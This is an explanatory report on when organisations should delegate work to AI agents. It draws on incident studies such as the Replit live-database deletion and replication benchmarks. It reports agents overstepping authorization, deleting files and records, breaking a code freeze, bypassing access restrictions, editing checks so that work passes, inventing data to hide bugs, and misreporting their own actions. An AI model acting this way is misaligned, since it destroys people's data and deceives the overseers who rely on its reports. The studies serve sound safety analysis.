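# When not to hand a task to an AI agent: the conditions under which agents fail in organisations

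## What it means to hand a task to an AI agent at work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results. These tools are ordinary office software functions, such as searching a mailbox, reading or changing a row in a database, sending a message, or paying an invoice. An agent at work therefore operates in live systems under a real account, and its mistakes affect those systems. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that agents have already deleted live databases and exposed patient records.

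Someone has to decide, for each task, whether to use an AI agent. That decision depends on the quality of the model and on the conditions in which it will work: how exactly someone has described the task, what the agent's account can access, what the agent will read while working, who would notice a wrong step and how much harm that step would do.

### How an agent works

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to answer suppliers' queries about late payment, and a supplier emails to ask why invoice 4417 is three weeks overdue. The software around the model, known as the harness, passes the model its instructions, a list of tools with short descriptions, and the text of the email. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as "look up invoice" and "4417". The model cannot open the accounts system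 itself, so the harness carries out the call, using whatever login the company has given it, and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

The result shows that the invoice is on hold because it does not match the purchase order. The model then calls up the purchase order, which lists 400 boxes where the invoice lists 440. Next it looks up the warehouse record, which shows that 440 boxes arrived. The model keeps choosing an action, taking it and reading the result until it gives a final answer or the harness reaches a step limit.

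So far the agent has only looked things up. Its next call could save a draft for a clerk, send the supplier an explanation, change the purchase order to 440, or release the hold so that the payment goes out. These four options sit side by side in the model's list of tools, but they differ a great deal for the company. Stein's study helps describe the difference by dividing tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Stein also separates narrow tools, which do one thing in one system, from general ones, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run any code. An invoice tool can do little besides fetch invoices, while a browser tool lets the agent attempt anything its account can do on any site it can open.

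Stein calls the agent's tools its action space. The organisation separately configures how long the agent runs before it must consult someone, so the same model with the same tools can stop for a person at every step or at none.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from fixed automation

When a chatbot misreads a purchase order, it produces a wrong paragraph. The clerk who reads it may catch the mistake, and nothing happens until the clerk acts. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) distinguish a language model on its own, which needs a person to act on its output, from an agent, which can act by itself, even on false information. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to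 a database. A company that has been happy with a chatbot's answers has therefore learned something about how often the model errs, but little about how much harm those errors would do once the model has tools.

Fixed automation, unlike an agent, is an ordinary program that follows the same written steps each time, with no model choosing among them. The manufacturer might have a script that compares every invoice with its purchase order, puts mismatches on hold and sends a standard notice. Such a script also takes actions, and can do damage quickly if it is badly written, but its author can read and test every branch before it runs. The script cannot cope with a supplier who quotes the wrong invoice number, asks two questions at once and attaches a photograph of a delivery note. An agent may cope, because nobody had to foresee that email and write a branch for it. For the same reason, nobody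 can list the agent's steps in advance, so a reviewer who wants to know beforehand what could go wrong has to look at its tools, account and limits instead.

Many organisations build agents that are close to fixed automation. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and teams told the researchers that they deliberately gave up capability to keep control. That figure may be out of date, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since reported that its coding agent was working alone for over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool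 calls*.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the American Law Institute's legal definition of agency to AI. Under that definition, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the other consents. Whether a program can consent is doubtful, but the rest of the definition fits AI agents well enough. At work, the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and may have to answer for what the agent did.

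An agent's permission is what the computer systems allow it to do. This is often more than its authorization, which is what the principal has agreed it may do.

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to list the files that look like duplicates in a folder of supplier contracts. The agent's account can create, change and delete files in that folder because the manager had it rename scans there last month. The agent makes the list and then deletes eleven older copies. The file server allows the deletions because the account has the right to delete, and the server cannot check that the manager asked only for a list. The agent had permission to delete the files, but the manager had not authorized it to do so. Even if all eleven were duplicates, the manager lost the chance to check whether any of them was the signed version before they were deleted.

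Other writers use these terms differently. Computer security specialists often use "principal" for the account to which a system grants access, and "authorize" for granting that access. Zhang and colleagues use "permission" for what this report calls authorization.

The limits of an agent's authorization matter because agents sometimes exceed them. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and developed 286 test tasks from them. Each task specifies the principal's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that lie outside the authorization. Those actions were technically possible in the test environment, but the agent could always finish the task without them. The researchers ran every task with four models, three harnesses and two reasoning settings, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action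 in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, harness and reasoning setting to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning before acting made almost no difference overall (19.3% at the low setting, 19.1% at the high one).

The stakes also made little difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the unauthorized action did direct harm and in 20.8% where it did not. A check for damage alone would miss the cases where an agent exceeded its authority without doing harm.

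The 19.2% figure is good evidence that an instruction alone does not reliably stop an agent from taking an unauthorized step that its account allows. It is not an estimate of how often this happens in an ordinary office, because the tasks are based on cases that had already gone wrong, and each contains some pressure towards the unauthorized step.

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which is older than the problem. It says that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), includes it among eight design principles for guarding stored data, and Levchenko (2017) was still teaching from the original text in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle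 was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when fewer programs hold a privilege, fewer can misuse it unintentionally, and an investigator has fewer to examine afterwards. The principle suits agents well because these reasons apply even when there is no attacker. If the finance manager's agent had had read-only access to the contracts folder, the eleven files would still be there, whatever commands the model generated.

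Under fail-safe defaults, another principle in the same list, the designer should start from no access and add what the job needs. If the designer forgets to grant something, the program fails and someone notices, whereas a forgotten restriction in a system that starts from full access may go unnoticed in normal use. Organisations frequently do the opposite with agents. Governance staff told Elsayed and Jones that agents usually run with the access of whoever created them.

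Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, narrows the gap between what the agent can do and what it is authorised to do, but does not close it. An agent that answers suppliers needs permission to send email, and the mail server will send an unauthorised promise of payment by Friday just as it sends a reply the company would stand behind. The organisation needs another control to cover the remaining gap, or it needs to reassign the task.

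### The four possible answers

In practice, the question "Should an agent do this?" has four answers, which differ in who chooses the steps and who takes the action that has an effect.

| Answer | Who chooses the steps | Who takes the action | Supplier queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does it | The person | The person | A clerk looks into the query and replies |
| Fixed automation does it | The programmer, beforehand | The program | A script emails each supplier the status of its invoices every Friday |
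| An agent prepares the work and a person acts | The model | The person | The agent gathers the records and drafts a reply, which a clerk checks and sends |
| An agent acts within limits | The model | The agent | The agent answers questions about status itself, but cannot change orders or release payments |

Organisations that have AI agents can easily overlook fixed automation. If most suppliers only want to know when their money will arrive, a script that sends out payment dates every Friday answers them before they ask, and does so consistently. A model is useful where the inputs vary too much for written rules. A person should handle queries where the reply commits the company to something, such as a dispute with a supplier it depends on.

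Having an agent prepare work for a person is often a safe compromise, but it requires restricting the agent's permissions as well as its instructions. If the instructions ask the agent only to draft emails but its account can send them, the agent is acting within limits rather than only preparing work, and the instruction is a weak limit. The person also has to check the draft properly, and the time this takes must be subtracted from whatever the agent saves.

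Different parts of a single task may well suit different people or tools. The agent could collect the invoice, order and delivery record. A clerk could then decide whether to accept the extra 40 boxes, and a script could release the payment once the clerk has recorded the decision.

In Pan and colleagues' survey of practitioners who build agents, 83% of those who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human work for the same purpose preferred the agent. All of them were already running an agent, so the figure excludes any organisations that tried one and went back to a script. The same study found that even agents facing outside customers typically supported experts, with people making the final check on the output.

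### How widely organisations use agents

Nobody has a good count of how many organisations use AI agents. Official statistics mostly measure AI of any kind, so they give an upper limit rather than an estimate. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which does not list agents separately, found that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI in a business function at 18% for the winter of 2025–26. Two-thirds of those firms used AI only to augment workers' tasks.

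One official survey, *AI Adoption Research*, did ask about agents. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology between February and May 2025. They found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or roughly one business in a hundred overall. They spoke to whoever was in charge of technology, so they would have missed agents that staff had set up on their own. The data is also more than a year old, which is a long time in AI.

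Later figures are higher, but they come from consultancies. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Yet a PwC survey of workers worldwide found that only 6% were using agents (The Irish Times, 2026). Both findings could be true, since a large company may be expanding agents in its IT department while most of its staff have never used one. According to the ONS, surveys of senior executives about AI in general also produce much higher figures than surveys that count direct use by workers or particular business functions.

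Studies agree more on what agents are used for. Stein examined 177,436 tools that developers published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Anthropic found that about half of the tool calls made through its public interface were for software engineering, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few per cent. Pan and colleagues found a wider spread among deployed systems, with finance and corporate services close behind technology. Their cases include agents that prepare insurance approvals for clinicians and help sales staff with customer care.

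Agents have changed most in how much they can alter. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use in Stein's data. Stein measured use by downloads from public repositories, which excludes companies' private tools and doesn't show whether anyone ran the downloaded tools, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares. Most of these action tools are for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Anthropic's own analysis, summarised by Latent Space, suggests that people still supervise much of this activity. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making a thousand calls a week would take about eight irreversible actions, though these figures are one vendor's estimates from its own traffic.

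## What reported incidents show about why agents cause harm

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software companies, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent writes and tests the code for an app that the customer describes in ordinary language. On 18 July Lemkin announced that the agent had deleted the app's live database. Commentators have since blamed the model, Replit and Lemkin. The cause matters to anyone deciding whether to use an agent, because an organisation can replace an unreliable model, but the replacement will fail too if the set-up is dangerous.

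### The Replit deletion

Lemkin had a prototype within hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register. A day later, he complained that the agent invented data and reports to hide bugs.

Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software or its data, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran destructive commands on the database, removing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles by SaaStr's own count. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but it is unclear how many concerned the freeze, because The Register reports that Lemkin mentioned them in connection with a video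 about several other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people.

The only explanation of why the agent ran the commands came from the agent itself. Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced an apology that blamed the deletion on panic at empty query results and called it "a catastrophic failure on my part". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible apology whether or not it matches what led to the command. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried the rollback function and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes.

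SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Over the following weekend the company began giving each app separate databases for development and live data. It also improved rollback and started work on a mode that let the agent discuss plans without changing anything. None of these changes enforced a code freeze. On 20 July Lemkin posted that Replit had no way to enforce one, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again.

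According to SaaStr's account, the biggest issue was the single database. Lemkin had assumed that the agent was experimenting on something separate from the live data, but a Replit app then used one database for both testing and live data. A command that cleared the test data would therefore also clear the live data, whichever model issued it.

Replit has since fixed this. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Publishing an app still applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, but Replit flags any that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. The fix reached some users later because duplicates of older apps kept using the original app's database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

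The story has large gaps as evidence about causes. Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and The Stack thought "production" was an overstatement for such a new project. The details he did publish are equally consistent with a model that ignores instructions and with a service that let development work touch live data.

### Rebuilding an incident with and without its hazard

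More than a year later a team at Texas A&M University found a way to separate such explanations. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat each incident report as a causal claim and test it by experiment. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, builds an offline copy of the incident that contains the hazard, meaning the feature of the working environment that turned an ordinary step into a harmful one. It also builds a control, a second copy that lacks only that hazard. The researchers then run several current models in both copies and compare how often harm occurs. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

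*effect = Pr(harm | hazard put in) − Pr(harm | hazard taken out)*

The researchers set the hazard themselves and hold everything else fixed, so the difference in outcomes measures the hazard's effect. A collection of news reports cannot provide this measurement because it contains only cases where something went wrong.

In the rebuild of the Replit incident, a user reports during a code freeze that the search for executives in a demo app is broken and asks the agent to fix it. According to the project's notes, the preview, test and live versions share one database. The test program starts by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. In the control version, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so the same command does no damage.

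The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This strongly supports SaaStr's view of the biggest issue, but no outsider knows which command the original agent ran, so the researchers had to reconstruct that step.

The average also doesn't show how much the choice of model affected this hazard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna lost no records in 60 repeated sessions, and the related GPT-5.6-sol lost none in three. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost records in one of three. Most of the losses must therefore have come from the other two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

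Wang and colleagues also ran the rebuild in two products that companies already use, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, leaving both unattended with approval prompts switched off. Both stopped and asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither lost any records. This is encouraging, but each product ran only three sessions. Six sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 39%, by the statistical method the researchers use elsewhere.

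AI models did most of the work of rebuilding the incidents, so the researchers added several checks on the quality of the rebuilds. A scripted reckless agent had to cause harm when the hazard was present and no harm when it was absent. A model from a different company reviewed each build, and a build failed if it contained pressure or prohibitions that were not in the incident report. Ordinary code, not a model, was used to determine from the final state of the files and records whether harm had occurred.

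Averages over many incidents deserve more trust than the result for any one of them. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, harm occurred about as often overall (in 11 of 30 sessions, compared with 11 of 33), but the two versions agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents.

### Results across 108 rebuilt incidents

The team collected 253 reports first published between January 2025 and October 2026 and built 108 replications covering 96 of the incidents. Each of the five models ran at least three times in every condition. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. With GPT-5.6-luna, harm occurred in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 control sessions, so the hazard added nearly 18 percentage points.

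The controls matter more here than the 18% to 33%, because they show that these models, given the same task and tools, almost never do the damage when the hazard is removed. In seven replications the control differed from the incident in more than the hazard, but these are too few to account for a gap of that size.

The 18% to 33% rates come from sessions that each contained a hazard that had already led an agent to cause harm, so they don't measure the chance of harm on an ordinary working day. The models were also more consistent on each hazard than the average suggests. GPT-5.6-luna ran 15 of the replications at least 30 times each. It never caused harm in five of them, caused harm in at least 27 of 30 sessions in seven, and fell in between in three. So a rate of 18% mostly means that the model fails nearly every time on some hazards and never on others. An organisation can therefore often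 expose a hazard of the first kind with a few trial runs in a realistic copy of its own systems.

The paper's headline figure is that 89% of replications reproduced the reported harm. In the main runs, the five models did so in 57 of 108, or just over half. The rest of the 89% comes from later attempts that used older or weaker models or restored details missing from the first build. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that the five newer models did not, including a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet.

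### What went wrong when the harm was real

Of the 199 incidents that met the team's criteria, 72 caused real harm outside a test. Another 89 were attacks that security researchers demonstrated on products, and the rest came from companies' own evaluations and from reports about attack campaigns. An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, but 62 of the 72 cases of real harm had no attacker. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction.

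In those 62 cases the agent was working on its task and ran into something ordinary that it did not treat as dangerous, such as a path to live data or an amount in the wrong unit. Data loss was the most common result, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases. Four causes account for 61 of the 72. The examples in the last column are invented to show how each might look in an accounts department.

| Cause | Meaning | Cases (of 72) | In an accounts department |
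|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acts on the wrong database, file, recipient, account or amount | 23 | It pays the right sum to the wrong supplier |
| Unchecked authority | The agent takes a high-impact step for which a person would have needed confirmation or faced a limit | 21 | It releases a large payment that a clerk would have had to get countersigned |
| Goal overreach | The agent leaves the scope of its task, or tampers with a check, to reach its goal | 10 | It edits a purchase order so that the invoice will match |
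| Instruction disregard | The agent breaks an explicit rule from its user | 7 | It sends a reply that it had orders only to draft |

In the DataTalks.Club incident, an agent acted on the wrong target. It ran a command to tear down cloud servers and took down the live site of an online learning community. Wang and colleagues give an example of unchecked authority, in which coding agents used employees' accounts to publish internal screenshots in public code repositories.

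The order of the causes is less certain than it appears in the table. Two AI models assigned the labels and a third settled their disagreements. When the third model later labelled the 72 cases again without seeing the earlier answers, it chose the same cause in 55. The difference between 23 and 21 is therefore too small to show which cause is more common. "Unchecked authority" is also partly a leftover category, since the labelling rules allow it only where no other cause fits. The Replit case could be labelled instruction disregard, because of the freeze, or wrong target, because of the shared database. The finding about attackers is firmer. The second labelling matched the first on whether there was an attacker in 66 of the 72 cases, and even if all six disputed cases involved one, 56 cases without an attacker would remain.

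### The Agent Incident Registry

A second collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), complicates the claim about attackers. It catalogues 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, and separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from flaws that someone had only demonstrated. For example, in 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak private data. The registry lists this as demonstrated because no source documented a customer who lost anything.

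Of the 487 records, 285 are researchers' demonstrations or flaws reported to vendors, and these include only five cases of realized harm. The other 202 are observed attacks or failures without an attacker, and they include 179 cases of realized harm. Someone who learned about agents mainly from security research would therefore have read about many attacks that had not yet hurt anybody.

But accidents make up a smaller share of real harm in the registry. Of its 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and a real party suffered, 34 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% of the real-harm cases in Wang and colleagues' collection. The most likely reason is that the two collections have different admission rules. Wang and colleagues set aside incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious and counted attack campaigns separately, whereas the registry includes observed attacks in the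 same total. The registry's search also starts in 2022 and stops earlier than theirs, and the number of reported accidents rose steeply during 2026. A large share of real harm therefore needs no attacker, but the size of that share depends on which incidents are counted.

Among generative agents in the registry that acted, the share of records with realized harm is 8% where a person had to approve the action and 54% where the agent was fully autonomous. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this gap as a measure of the danger of autonomy. Nearly all the approval-gated records are demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone, while many of the fully autonomous records describe actual attacks and failures. When the researchers reweighted the whole catalogue so that each group had the same mix of record types, the shares were 41% and 45%.

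For judging the conditions of a task, the registry's most important finding is that the public record omits a lot of information. The agent's access to tools is listed as unknown in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources give no information on how any safeguard performed. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in which incidents they collect and how they classify them.

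### 547 failures of coding agents

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 user complaints from the public issue pages of 13 coding models and tools, filtered them with three language models, and read the remaining 789 by hand. They confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use, with no malicious prompt involved. On a five-point severity scale, they rated 176 of these high, meaning severe damage that takes extensive work to undo, and 150 critical, meaning immediate harm that nobody can reverse.

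In one critical case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a large commercial database at $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. Everything worked, and no warning appeared. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for a set-up that should have cost about $30. The agent would have passed a test of whether it had completed its task.

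The most common failure, in 221 of the 547 reports, was that the agent violated an explicit instruction. Destructive operations came next, in 134 reports, and in 100 the agent got around an access restriction. A report could count in more than one of these categories. Bug fixing and system configuration together account for over 65% of the reports, and Al Hasan and Biswas recommend tighter restrictions on agents that do this kind of work.

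That advice is sensible, but these counts only weakly support it, because developers may ask coding agents to fix bugs more often than they ask for anything else. The severity ratings are slightly better evidence because they compare failures with one another. About 65% of bug-fixing failures were rated high or critical, compared with less than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the paper's strong language suggests. People also seldom complain publicly about trivial mistakes, which raises the share of severe cases across all types of task.

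### What incident reports cannot establish

These collections can show how agents cause harm but not how often, because none of them records how often agents worked without trouble. The 72 reported cases of real harm came from an unknown number of sessions. If it was 700, no sensible organisation would use agents, but if it was 700 million, many would accept the risk for most tasks.

The incident collections also lean heavily towards software. Coding agents account for 67 of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, including 21 of the 25 cases of a wrong target, and for all 547 complaints. An angry programmer whose database has been deleted has a public place to complain. A company whose agent sends slightly wrong refunds to a few hundred customers may never notice, and has little reason to publish the error if it does. The same mechanisms should cause harm in office work, because office systems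 also have shared accounts and confusing names, but the proportions may differ. The collections are also not fully independent of one another, because both catalogues draw on the same public reports and both include the Replit incident.

Reports can also be wrong about whether an agent caused the harm. In October 2026, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series on the Swedish broadcaster TV4. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as disputed. Two days later, TV4 was blaming human error and a failed backup, as Prada reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026). The season needed a complete re-edit, and the premiere slipped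 to 2027. Priestley (2026) also reported the broadcaster's denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

TV4 was investigating its own mistake, but its account is more accurate than the headline. Wang and colleagues classed the story as one of two, out of 253 reports, that were contradicted by their own sources. They could not confirm another seven and had to correct 76, about three in ten, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. Although the story was wrong about who deleted the television series' footage, it still shows the value of a backup, which would have limited the damage whether a person or a program had made the mistake.

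### Is the model or the environment to blame?

Al Hasan and Biswas mostly blame the model. The contributing factor they identified most often, in 244 of the 547 reports, was that the model gave the user's restrictions too little weight against the main task. When they examined 15 reports more closely, they attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task.

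The second claim has better evidence than the first. Al Hasan and Biswas inferred causes from written complaints about failures, so they had no successful sessions for comparison, and they call their sample of 15 preliminary. Some of their evidence is agents' explanations of their own behaviour, which Wang and colleagues disregard because agents often misreport what they did.

Wang and colleagues compared the harm rates of all five models across all the replications. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. Every model caused the harm at least once in 18 replications, no model did in 51, and the models differed in the remaining 39. One of the most lopsided results came from replicating an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into government health portals, leading to an Australian government investigation in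 September 2026. The models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 control sessions.

The model's 2% share of the variance depends on which incidents and models the researchers compared, so it doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from the model. They picked incidents to be as varied as possible, while the five models are all recent and fairly similar in ability. The models' share would surely have been larger if they had included the older models that repeated another 23 incidents. Even among the five, the highest harm rate is nearly double the lowest. The tests by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, also showed a wide gap between the best and worst combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting.

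Some failures are also clearly caused by the model itself. Wang and colleagues reran 208 harmful sessions from the first harmful step with the same model, changing one thing each time. In most sessions where they could identify a cause, the task had asked for the harmful step or nothing had pointed out the hazard to the agent. But in 42 sessions the agent still took the step with a warning directly in front of it, and 37 of those sessions involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

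Much of the dispute disappears once we accept that an accident can have two causes, each of them necessary. Lemkin would have kept his data if the agent had respected the freeze, or if the development database had been separate from the live one. The second cause is more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a task, because they can find out in an afternoon whether the test and live systems share a database and have someone separate them. They can only estimate whether a given model will respect a freeze on a given day, and they can do little to change that beyond choosing another model.

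### Will better models end the problem?

These failures may be temporary, because models improve quickly. An organisation might reasonably wait for a model that notices the shared database by itself, and some evidence supports this view. After the main study, Wang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of the sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63.

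Claude Sonnet 5.5 also avoided some mistakes that earlier models had repeated. In one incident, a user's files were stored in Apple's iCloud and only empty placeholders remained on the computer. An agent tidying the folders copied the placeholders, checked that the copies matched, and deleted the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code both repeated this mistake in every session, because the copies did match the placeholders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cause the harm in this case, or in four others where at least four of the five earlier models had repeated it.

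Still, the newer model's 12% is close to the best earlier model's 15%, and its 95% interval runs from 9% to 18%, so the difference may be chance. The 63 replications are also not a fair sample, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies on another 30 and a set-up error removed the remaining 15. A stronger model than any of these six may do better, but it would have to do much better to match the controls, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 1 of 328 sessions. On this evidence, removing the hazard reduced harm far more than changing the model did.

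Agents that make fewer errors per task can still cause more harm in total, because people give better agents more to do. If the error rate halves while the number of risky tasks triples, the expected number of accidents rises by half. Stein's figures on the growth of action tools suggest that organisations are already handing over more consequential work. In Wang and colleagues' collection, reported incidents without an attacker rose even as models improved, from 13 in the whole of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Wider use and closer press attention probably explain much of that rise, and without a count of safe sessions nobody can tell whether agents became more or less reliable per task.

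An organisation that waits for a better model also has to know when the model is good enough for its own systems. GPT-5.6-luna went 60 sessions without a loss in the rebuilt Replit case, which would justify some confidence about that case. But in all 30 sessions of another test in the same series, it ran a clean-up script that reached into the user's home directory.

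## Defining the task before handing it over

Suppose a manager at the manufacturer tells an agent to "clear out the old supplier records". The instruction doesn't specify whether "old" means no orders for one year or for five, whether to delete the records or archive them, or what to do about suppliers with unpaid invoices. A new clerk would probably ask. The agent may ask too, or it may make a plausible guess on each point, delete 300 records and report that the job is done, in which case the manager learns what it guessed only after the records are gone.

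Many of the hazards in the reported incidents were in databases and accounts that only a specialist could change. A gap in an instruction is easier to fix, because the person handing over the task can add the missing sentence.

### What agents do with vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents respond to such gaps. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 routine jobs in running and updating software, such as deleting an abandoned draft of a program or returning a test site to its previous version. Each job has 32 versions of the instruction, all with the same files, tools and correct action. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the work is on a contained system or a shared live one. Five combinations of model and harness ran all 2,208 instructions with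 approval prompts switched off.

Identifying the target mattered most. When the instruction gave the target's unique name, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", that figure fell to 9%, and in 75% the agent acted on something it should have left alone. Part of that fall is unavoidable, since nobody could reliably pick the right candidate from such a phrase. But the agents could have stopped to ask, and they acted in 36% to 81% of all runs with an ambiguous phrase, depending on the combination.

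Vague wording about the action did less harm, lowering the share of correct runs from 51% to 29%. Agents were about as likely to act when the job was on a shared live system (64% of runs) as when it was not (65.5%). Adding the exact name of the record to an instruction therefore probably helps more than adding "this is the live system".

Across all runs, including those where the agent did nothing, agents acted on the wrong target or went too far 27% to 46% of the time. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only runs in which they acted. The models tested included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may guess less often.

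Agents vary too much in how often they ask about missing information for users to rely on them to do so. DeepSeek-V4 asked a question in 2% of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Agents also asked more readily about an unclear target than about an unclear purpose. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can see three candidate files and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing definite to ask about.

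An agent can also do the requested job and then do things nobody asked for. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and a third held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. The researchers then took 76 tasks and removed only the passage that stated what the agent was allowed to touch. For Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model, out-of-scope actions rose from none to 17.1% of runs, and two other models showed similar rises. In a broader set of tasks, where the phrasing and files also varied, removing the passage added only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope seems to help, but a 17-point difference is closer to the best case than to the usual one.

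A follow-up paper, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), produced a benchmark called OverEager, in which agents took out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the testing software steered runs towards the kinds of task that had already caused trouble and added text or files to make overstepping more likely. The individual cases are more useful. In one, four agents were told to move an old database to a new layout and reuse the existing configuration, and all four copied the live system's password into a file. The instruction could arguably be read as permitting that. The writer could have prevented the misreading by adding that the new file should refer to the password by its variable name and never contain it.

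The two studies differ on which harness is safest. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates in the first (0.2% to 4.5%) but, with a different model, the highest in the second (57.2%). The second study also counted files that the agent added without being asked, which may explain some of the reversal. Even with a cautious harness, an organisation still needs to take care over its instructions.

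### What a written task should contain

The $2,400 cloud bill described earlier shows what a few lines missing from a task definition can cost. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the dataset was only 35 MB, roughly the size of ten photographs. The agent did not check its size, compare prices or look for services the developer already had. Microsoft explains that Azure, its cloud service, charges for a database's computing power by the capacity reserved, not the amount used, so a nearly idle database can cost as much as a busy one. At $375 a month for six months, the database alone accounts for about $2,250 of the bill.

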